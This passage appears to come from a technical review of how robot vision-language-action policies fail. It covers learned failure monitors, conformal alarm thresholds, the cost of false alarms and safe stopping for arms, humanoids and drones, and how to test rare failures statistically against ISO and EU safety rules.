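SAFE, the monitor that Gu's group proposed, uses a small network to compute a failure score from the vector in the policy's last layer rather than from the policy's output. The researchers trained the network on successful and failed runs of several tasks and tested it on other tasks. Across four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, it reached an average ROC-AUC of 78% on the new tasks, compared with 74% for the best alternative. SAFE adds less than 1 ms of computing time.

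SAFE's training labels cover whole runs, so the normal first seconds of a failed run count as failure. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, instead marked the moment the robot went off course in 15% of the training runs. On seven new tasks, this raised the ROC-AUC for telling failing moments apart from normal ones. It rose from 77% with SAFE to 91% for π0 and from 82% to 86% for π0-FAST, but did not improve for OpenVLA. When the policies failed, π0 often repeated unsuccessful grasps, π0-FAST tended to swing about, and OpenVLA often stopped moving.

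Park, Li and colleagues avoid marking these moments by hand. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, treats the sharpest rise in its own score as the start of the failure and is trained to give higher scores after that point than before it. On a real robot arm moving cubes, its balanced accuracy was 97% on familiar tasks and 91% on new ones, compared with 99% and 80% for SAFE.

### Falling behind schedule

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use the same kind of internal numbers to estimate how much of the task remains. They label each moment of a successful run with the share of time left, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and fit a linear function that predicts it. At run time, the failure score is

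$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\left(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\hat\zeta_t$ is the estimated share remaining and $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. If the example arm usually takes 30 seconds, half the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the probe estimates 80%, the score is 0.3.

The method needs no failed runs for training and takes 0.026 ms. In 600 simulated runs with π0.5, it reached a ROC-AUC of 91%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, however, it detected only 19% of failures by halfway through the episode and 64% by the end.

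On a real arm, the ROC-AUC for separating failing moments from normal ones was 78% overall but only 26% for pouring coffee beans, which can spill by chance even when the motion looks normal. In a second test that used probes trained on other tasks, pouring scored 84%. Each task had only 20 runs, so neither pouring figure is reliable.

### Predicting what a chunk will do

The monitors described so far assess the current state or the policy's apparent uncertainty. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also checks the action chunk the robot is about to execute. It trains a detector to recognize failure in camera images. A second network uses the current image features and the proposed chunk to predict the features after the motion. The same detector evaluates both the current and predicted features, and the monitor raises an alarm if either state looks too risky.

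The prediction depends on the proposed motion. When the researchers replaced it with a chunk from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%.

ReAP could in principle stop a bad random draw before the arm moves. But a draw that occurs once in 100,000 tokens will rarely appear in ReAP's training runs, so its prediction for that draw may be poor. In the real-robot tests, the software recorded the alarms but did not act on them.

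The table compares several monitors on the same recorded LIBERO runs. "First alarm" is the average share of a failed run that had passed before the alarm, with missed failures counted as 100%. The last column gives the time per check with π0.5, which takes 67 ms by itself.

| Monitor | OpenVLA: balanced accuracy | OpenVLA: first alarm | π0: balanced accuracy | π0: first alarm | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
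| Sentinel's disagreement score | not tested | not tested | 57.8% | 23.5% | 224 ms |
| FIPER | 80.8% | 81.2% | 86.6% | 51.8% | 225 ms |
| SAFE | 68.7% | 64.1% | 86.9% | 37.8% | 67 ms |
| ReAP | 77.0% | 32.6% | 86.5% | 39.5% | 81 ms |

With π0, SAFE, ReAP and FIPER are equally accurate, but FIPER raises the alarm later than the other two. With OpenVLA, FIPER is the most accurate, but its alarms come so late that intervening may help little.

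### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Most of these monitors set their alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which needs only successful runs. In the simplest version, an engineer records 19 successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and uses the largest of these as the threshold. The highest score in a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it ranks first and causes a false alarm is 1 in 20.

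With $M$ runs and a target false-alarm rate $\delta$, the threshold is the score at rank

$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

counted from the lowest. Agia's and Römer's groups each used ten successful runs for their real robots. With so few, even the highest score guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or 9%. Some monitors let the threshold vary during the run because normal scores do, but the guarantee still comes from comparing new runs with old ones.

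The guarantee applies to whole runs. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per 30-second run, an arm that works without a break could raise six false alarms an hour. The guaranteed rate is also an average across runs. If the rate is 2% for the 90% of runs with ordinary cups and 32% for the 10% with glass cups, the overall rate is still 5%.

The guarantee does not cover missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. Römer and colleagues point out that a similar guarantee for detecting failures would require data from failed runs.

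The ranking argument also requires exchangeability, which means that the new run must be statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. A different cup, a moved camera or a worn gripper can break this condition. A new sampling temperature can also break it by changing how much the draws disagree. FIPER's stricter threshold was set for false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, but the actual rate was 16% in tests that included altered objects and starting positions. Conditions like these also make failures more likely, so the guarantee is weakest when the monitor is most needed. After any such change, an engineer has to record new successful runs and reset the threshold.

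### Can the run still be saved?

Even a correct alarm is of little use if it comes too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RESCUE* by restarting simulated runs of two VLA models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO tasks. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps and started 128,340 new branches from these saved states.

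In some branches, the policy continued with small random errors added to its movements. In others, the arm carried out a scripted recovery in which it froze, sometimes lowered its gripper and let go, and then pulled back before the policy took over again. The researchers counted a failure as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from at least one saved state was 50% or more.

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on a version of the benchmark with altered conditions. Continuing could have saved 14 of these runs, or 34 with the scripted recovery as a second option. For those 34, the last good opportunity to save the run typically came at step 64 of 220.

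Without the added random errors, continuing rescued none of the 61 failures that the researchers could replay exactly, while the scripted recovery rescued 31. A little randomness can therefore rescue a policy that would otherwise repeat its failure, but the scripted recovery rescued many more. With a deliberately weakened policy, however, continuing could save 50 of 51 failures and the scripted recovery only 43.

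### When an alarm pays for itself

Suppose every alarm makes the robot stop, reset the scene and try again. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the time the robot would have wasted before the time limit. A false alarm costs an unnecessary reset and a new attempt, minus the time the interrupted run would still have taken. The monitor breaks even when the total saving equals the total loss. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues turn this into a maximum false-alarm rate:

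$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{\Delta+C}$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures detected, and $c$ is the cost of one time step. Failed runs last $T_f$ steps, and the alarm comes at step $t_d$ on average. $\Delta$ is the cost of the unnecessary reset minus the time saved by interrupting a successful run, and $C$ is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start.

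The unit of cost is one reset, and a typical successful run of 97 steps costs a tenth of that. One of the monitors they tested raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time. For OpenVLA-OFT under altered conditions, 1,000 runs would look like this:

- About 137 runs fail. The monitor detects 121 of them, on average 87 steps before the time limit. Each detection saves 0.09 resets, or 10.8 in total.
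- The other 863 runs would succeed. Each false alarm costs 1.24 resets: 1 for the reset and 0.30 for completing the task again, minus 0.06 for the time saved.
- The monitor can therefore afford $10.8/1.24=8.7$ false alarms, which is 1.0% of the successful runs.

The researchers tuned the monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5%, but on new runs the rate was 7.25%. That means about 63 false alarms per 1,000 runs and a net loss of 67 resets.

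Even an ideal detector that recognized every failure at the first step would save only 31 resets per 1,000 runs. A false-alarm rate of 2.0% to 3.3% would cancel that saving, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms occur. None of the real monitors demonstrably produced a net saving in the two main tests. A monitor modelled on SAFE did produce one in a test where 34% of runs failed, because there were more failures to cut short.

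A timer that stopped every run at step 168 did better than the motion monitor. It used 0.004 more resets per completed task than never intervening, compared with 0.084 more for the monitor. The benchmark favours a timer because every failure in it was a run that reached the time limit.

Starting the scripted recovery instead of a reset also makes false alarms less wasteful. It cut the overhead by a factor of 3 to 13, but still didn't make any monitor clearly worthwhile in the main tests.

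This calculation counts only time and resets, so the result changes when a failure can injure someone or break something. Suppose one failure in 1,000 causes damage that the operator considers as bad as 1,000 resets, and detection always prevents the damage. Each detection then saves 1.09 resets instead of 0.09. A false alarm wastes the equivalent of 1.40 resets instead of 1.24, because the new attempt carries the same risk of damage. The break-even false-alarm rate rises from 1.0% to 10.9%, so the monitor with 7.25% false alarms becomes worth using.

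This assumes that the alarm comes before the damage, but the motion monitor's alarms came at step 133 on average, long after the gripper would have hit a hand in its path. An operator may also refuse to put a price on an injury and instead set a maximum acceptable risk. Speed limits and filters then have to keep the risk within that maximum without relying on the monitor.

### What stopping means for different robots

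An arm bolted to a table has the simplest safe state, which is standing still with its brakes on. Cutting the power immediately can spill a full cup, and any joint without a brake will sag under the arm's weight. Slowing the arm before applying the brakes is gentler but takes longer. Stopping from 0.5 m/s at 1 m/s², for example, takes half a second. The stop procedure needs to handle the gripper separately, because some grippers hold on when they lose power and others let go. If the arm has trapped someone's hand against the table, locked brakes keep it trapped, so people nearby need a way to release the joints or back the arm away.

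A two-legged robot falls if it freezes mid-step, because for small movements its body behaves like an upside-down pendulum:

$$\ddot x=\frac{g}{h}\,x$$

where $x$ is the horizontal distance between its centre of mass and the point of support, $h$ is the height of the centre of mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $h=0.9$ m, an offset of 2 cm grows to 27 cm in one second. To stop from a walking speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot has to place a foot about $0.5\sqrt{h/g}=0.15$ m ahead of its centre of mass.

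A two-legged robot has to step into its safe state, such as standing on both feet or, better, kneeling. An alarm can shut off the VLA model, but the balance controller must keep running, because cutting all power would drop the robot onto whatever is beside it. A four-legged robot can reach a safe state more easily because it can usually lower itself to the ground from a standing position.

A multirotor drone cannot stay safely in the air indefinitely. If its motors stop at 10 m, it hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at 14 m/s. Hovering gives it time, but only while it has battery power and a reliable estimate of its position. If unfamiliar camera images triggered the alarm, the drone may not be able to use the same camera to find a clear place to land.

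The operator therefore has to choose landing sites before take-off and set up a simple flight controller that can reach them without the VLA model. If the battery will last three more minutes and a person may take two minutes to respond, one of those sites must always be less than a minute's flight away.

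## Testing how often the system fails

When the example arm drops a cup, the cause may be an unlucky token, an awkward cup position, a worn gripper or a training run that turned out badly. A single success rate combines failures from all these causes. Each cause has a different remedy, so a useful test varies one of them at a time.

### Separating the draw from the scene

Suppose the arm succeeds in 80% of runs. It may have an 80% chance in every scene, or it may always succeed in 80% of scenes and always fail in the rest. A benchmark that runs each scene once gives the same result in both cases. If $p_s$ is the chance of success in scene $s$ and $\bar p$ is the average over scenes, the variance of a single outcome has two parts:

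$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\,p_s(1-p_s)\,]}_{\text{random draws}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_s)}_{\text{scenes}}$$

The total variance is 0.16 in both cases, but it comes entirely from the random draws in the first and entirely from differences between scenes in the second. Running every scene twice distinguishes the two cases, because the outcome would change between runs for 32% of scenes in the first case and for none in the second.

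In a simulator, an engineer can separate the causes in four steps:

1. Fix the scene and the model, and change only the seed that controls sampling.
2. Reuse the same set of sampling seeds in many different scenes.
3. Repeat some runs with both fixed. Any remaining difference comes from rounding, timing or the simulator.
4. Run the same scenes with greedy decoding, or with fixed starting noise in a flow policy.

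The software should derive the seed for each random draw from the run, the chunk and the token position. Otherwise, one extra draw early in a run shifts all the later ones, so two runs that should differ in one choice differ in hundreds. The log should record these seeds and the token probabilities.

A test report has to say what each seed changed, because "three seeds" can mean different things. *ActionCache* (2026) uses one seed for the task setting and another for the action noise. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026), the seed controls how the simulator resets and orders the tasks.

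Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) carried out the first step on a large scale in *Beyond Visual Quality*. They ran a policy that starts from random noise in 720 simulated kitchen scenes, with 16 noise seeds per scene. The first seed succeeded in 64.3% of scenes. At least one seed succeeded in 77.4%, and the other 22.6% failed with every seed. If every scene had offered the same 64.3% chance of success, almost no scene would have failed all 16 tries.

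Of the scenes that failed at first, about 37% succeeded with another draw and 63% never did. The results varied by task: success in setting up a coffee mug rose from 20% to 63%, while success in moving an object from the counter to the cabinet stayed at 63%. Sixteen failures don't prove that the policy can't succeed in a scene, since a policy with a 17% chance of success per run would still fail 16 times in a row about 5% of the time.

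The researchers also looked for individual decisions where the random draw affected the outcome. They restored the simulator to 48 saved moments, executed 16 different draws from each, and let the same policy finish the task. At 42 of these moments, all 16 draws led to the same result. The six moments with mixed results came from two of the four tasks tested.

To compare greedy decoding with sampling, an engineer should run both on the same scenes and count only the scenes where they disagree. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, use McNemar's test for such comparisons. If $b$ scenes succeed only with the first method and $c$ only with the second, the test computes

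$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose that, out of 500 scenes, sampling succeeds where greedy decoding fails in 30, and greedy decoding succeeds where sampling fails in 18. Sampling's success rate is then 2.4 percentage points higher, but $\chi^2=2.5$, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. This version of the test assumes the 500 scenes are independent, so counting repeated runs of a few scenes as separate scenes would overstate the evidence.

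### The same robot, tested twice

Nobody can restore a real robot's scene exactly between runs. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) tested four kinds of policy on a low-cost arm that had to put a green ball into a basket. Cowling made twelve comparisons, each running one trained model twice on the same ten ball placements. The outcome changed between the two runs in 40 of 120 cases. If every run had been an independent draw at the model's average success rate, 44 changes would be expected, so the ball's placement did little to predict the result.

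One retested model succeeded seven times out of ten and then, six days later, only twice. The retested models all start from random noise, which could explain many of the changes in their results. But an operator also placed the balls by hand, and the camera recordings suggest that the layouts in two blocks of tests did not match the plan. The felt balls wore down, the lighting changed, and the operator's score sheet did not match the recordings in 2% of all episodes.

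ACT, one of the four policies, normally runs without a random draw, so retesting it would have shown how often outcomes change for other reasons. Because it wasn't retested, the 40 changes don't measure the effect of sampling. An operator could measure that effect by alternating runs with fixed and fresh noise on the same day.

### Why averages are steadier than single runs

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, ran a real-robot benchmark of 18 tasks three times, with ten trials per task in each round. For the three policies tested, the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points, but on single tasks it reached 23.1 points. A deviation of that size means two rounds had the same number of successes and the third differed by four.

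A controller's average success rate can be stable even when individual runs are unpredictable, because independent variations largely cancel out. Suppose the example arm has a 90% chance of succeeding with each of 500 cups. Between two full tests, about 90 cups change outcome, but the overall success rate typically varies by only 1.3 points. The average therefore describes the controller well overall but is little help in predicting whether the arm will fail on the next cup.

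Yang, Lin and colleagues measured the same effect with the scenes fixed and only the action noise changing. They tested one version of a GR00T model ten times on a single task. Its success rate ranged from 12% to 28% with 50 runs per test, and from 19.6% to 22.6% with 500. Many papers claim progress based on differences smaller than the 16-point gap seen with 50 runs.

Small effects can disappear when even a large paired test is repeated. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) changed six conditions, such as the camera angle and the lighting, first one at a time and then all together, in 400 matched simulated cases. They counted the cases where a policy succeeded under every single change but failed under the combination, and the cases where the opposite happened. When they repeated the test with a new seed for the three policies that use randomness, the rates of these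 two outcomes changed by at most 2.75 percentage points.

The difference between the two rates was less reliable, though larger differences persisted. For π0.5 at medium severity, the difference went from −7 to −3 points, and for another policy, SmolVLA, a 5.5-point gain was no longer distinguishable from zero.

A random policy would change some outcomes even if nothing in the scene changed, so stable rates don't prove that combining the changes caused each new failure. But individual results can also shift without sampling. UniVLA, which wasn't among the three random policies, had a different outcome in 29% of cases at the mildest severity.

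### Luck in training

Two networks trained on the same data can also differ, because training shuffles the examples and adds noise. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldToken*, trained a pair of networks for each of 25 combinations of model size and dataset size, and evaluated each network three times. Success rates within a pair differed by up to 4 percentage points. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.7 points across three training runs.

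Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations. With the four resulting models, the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of ten runs. The models' errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1%, according to *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), so the usual check before deployment would have missed the difference in how often the arm moved.

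The operator typically paused for 2.8 seconds at the start of each demonstration. With another policy, Diffusion Policy, the arm never started in 106 of 110 runs, but after this pause was cut from the demonstrations, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. Both policies draw random noise, so randomness alone didn't prevent them from repeating a pause they had learned. Anyone deploying a robot has to test the exact network that will run it, since a good result for one training run doesn't show that the next will work.

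### How little a clean record proves

Dangerous failures are rare enough that a test may contain none. If the chance of one is $p$ per run and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A test of 500 episodes without a dangerous failure shows only, with 95% confidence, that the dangerous failure rate is below about 0.6% per episode. If each episode lasts 30 seconds, the test covers 4.2 hours of motion, but at that limit the arm could still have a dangerous failure every 84 minutes on average. If one dangerous failure occurs in $n$ episodes, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, which is 0.95% for 500 episodes.

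The formula is valid only if the runs are independent, so repeated greedy runs of an identical simulated scene may count as only one run. On a production line, a part left in the wrong place can affect every job that follows. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) calculates that a robot with a 95% success rate per job completes 20 jobs in a row only 36% of the time if the jobs are independent, and warns that they can become dependent if the scene is never reset.

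To show that dangerous failures happen less than once per million hours, an operator needs about 3 million hours without one. A thousand arms running day and night would take 125 days to reach that total. Changing the weights, the temperature or the kind of cup during that time would weaken the case for counting the earlier hours.

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, uses rates of this size. It grades each safety function, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, by its average probability of failing dangerously per hour:

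| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed to show this by testing | One robot running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| b | below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| c | below 3 in 1 million | 1 million | 114 years |
| d | below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years |
| e | below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |

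Manufacturers calculate the rate instead of testing for 342 years. The calculation uses failure data for relays, sensors and processors, and accounts for duplicate channels and the share of faults that the system detects by itself. These methods work because engineers know how such parts fail. Nobody has comparable data for predicting when a network will give a dangerous token the highest score. The levels also apply to safety functions rather than to the whole robot, so a VLA model can be compared with them but can't be assigned one.

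### What standards and law require

ISO 10218:2025, the safety standard for industrial robots, replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the people nearby. The 2011 edition generally required performance level d for safety-related controls. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, and adds cybersecurity. The standard doesn't set an acceptable failure rate for a learned policy that chooses the robot's motions.

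Humanoids fall when they lose power, and a separate standard for them, ISO 25785-1, is still in preparation. It is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, including legged ones. Until it is published, a manufacturer has to justify its own safe state and fallback through a risk assessment.

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", it requires control systems that keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and let people correct it at any time. Software-based safety systems in such machines must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be available for a year.

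An independent body must assess systems in which self-evolving machine learning ensures a safety function. How far this wording covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training is open to interpretation. This ambiguity matters less for a VLA model that only proposes motions while a conventional safety controller protects people, but it would be central if a manufacturer relied on a learned filter for that protection.

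### Why safety cases rest on simpler layers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a VLA-controlled arm, the manufacturer can assume that the model might command full speed at any moment. If a separate speed limiter fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the arm exceeds its speed limit less than once in a million hours, whatever the model's sampling temperature. The manufacturer can support that claim with component data, without estimating the model's failure rate.

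This works only for hazards that the layer controls. It doesn't control spills of hot drinks, so for those the manufacturer must either add another layer, such as a cup lid or a barrier, or rely on evidence about the model. Such evidence can support a claimed failure rate of one in a few hundred runs, but it can hardly support one in a million hours.

If the case relies on several layers, it also has to show that they don't share a cause of failure. Suppose the model commands a dangerous movement once every ten hours and a camera-based filter misses one in 1,000 of these. If the two fail independently, a dangerous movement gets through once in 10,000 hours. But if both use the same camera, a smudge on the lens could cause the model to command a dangerous movement and the filter to miss it.

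### What targeted tests add

Engineers can find rare failures sooner by deliberately searching for them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes falsification, which searches for individual failures, from estimating how likely failure is. A search might find that the arm hits a glass cup when sunlight comes from the left. That helps engineers fix the fault, but it doesn't show how often the fault would occur in use.

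Importance sampling can estimate the rate. The tester makes failures more common on purpose and then gives each one less weight:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\,y_i\text{ is a failure}\,]$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a run under normal conditions, $q$ is its probability in the test, and the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a harmful token normally has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the tester raises it to 1 in 10. In 1,000 draws it appears about 100 times. Each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the total is about 0.01 failures in 1,000 draws, which is the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million draws to produce the token 100 times.

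The same method works for rare scenes. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a policy for a four-legged robot failed in about 3.6 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, uniform testing would take about 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100. The paper therefore proposes testing difficult situations more often and correcting for it.

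*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often the decoder itself produces a rare output. The method alters a copy of a language model so that it produces the unwanted output more often. The researchers tested it on more than 300 rare events with probabilities down to one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to check, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of the two models tested, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

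A token-based robot policy samples its commands in the same way, but these tests involved only text. Testing a robot would also require a simulator to determine how each rare sequence affects the cup and the people nearby. If the altered model never produces one of the types of failure, the estimate will be too low, without any warning.

A tester can also force the controller to draw the harmful token and check whether the safeguards stop it. In the earlier calculation, the arm drew about 2.5 harmful tokens an hour at temperature 1, so each forced draw replaces about 0.4 hours of normal motion. If the safeguards stop all of 300 forced draws in varied, realistic scenes, they miss fewer than 1% at 95% confidence. This token would then cause harm at most once every 40 hours on average. Lowering that limit to once per million hours would take 7.5 million forced draws, all of them stopped. Only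 a simulator could provide that many, and the result would depend on how accurately it models the physics.

### What incident reports show

In tests with real robots, 127 of Cowling's 1,340 scored episodes ended in a collision. The arm knocked the ball out of play 79 times and hit the basket 25 times, the table 19 times and the camera four times. Chen, Chen and colleagues, who also tested real robots, report that one model, DM0, often moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely or intervene. Neither paper reports an injury or traces these movements to a random draw.

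In two widely reported cases outside research papers, the cause was also either something other than random sampling or unknown. In a 2025 video, a Unitree H1 humanoid hanging from a support thrashed violently. Its operator explained that a whole-body control policy had been running while the robot's feet were off the ground. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure, a humanoid maker, alleged in a lawsuit that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure disputed the lawsuit's claims.

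None of these accounts traces harm to a sampled command. That is weak evidence that sampling is harmless, because an outside observer can't tell from a video whether the robot acted on an unlikely token or the most likely one. An investigator with a full log could rerun the model on the recorded input, once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times with sampling. If the greedy run and nearly all the sampled runs gave the same dangerous command, sampling wasn't the cause. If only one or two of the sampled runs gave it, the random draw would be the likely trigger, and the investigator would still have to ask why no safeguard stopped the command.
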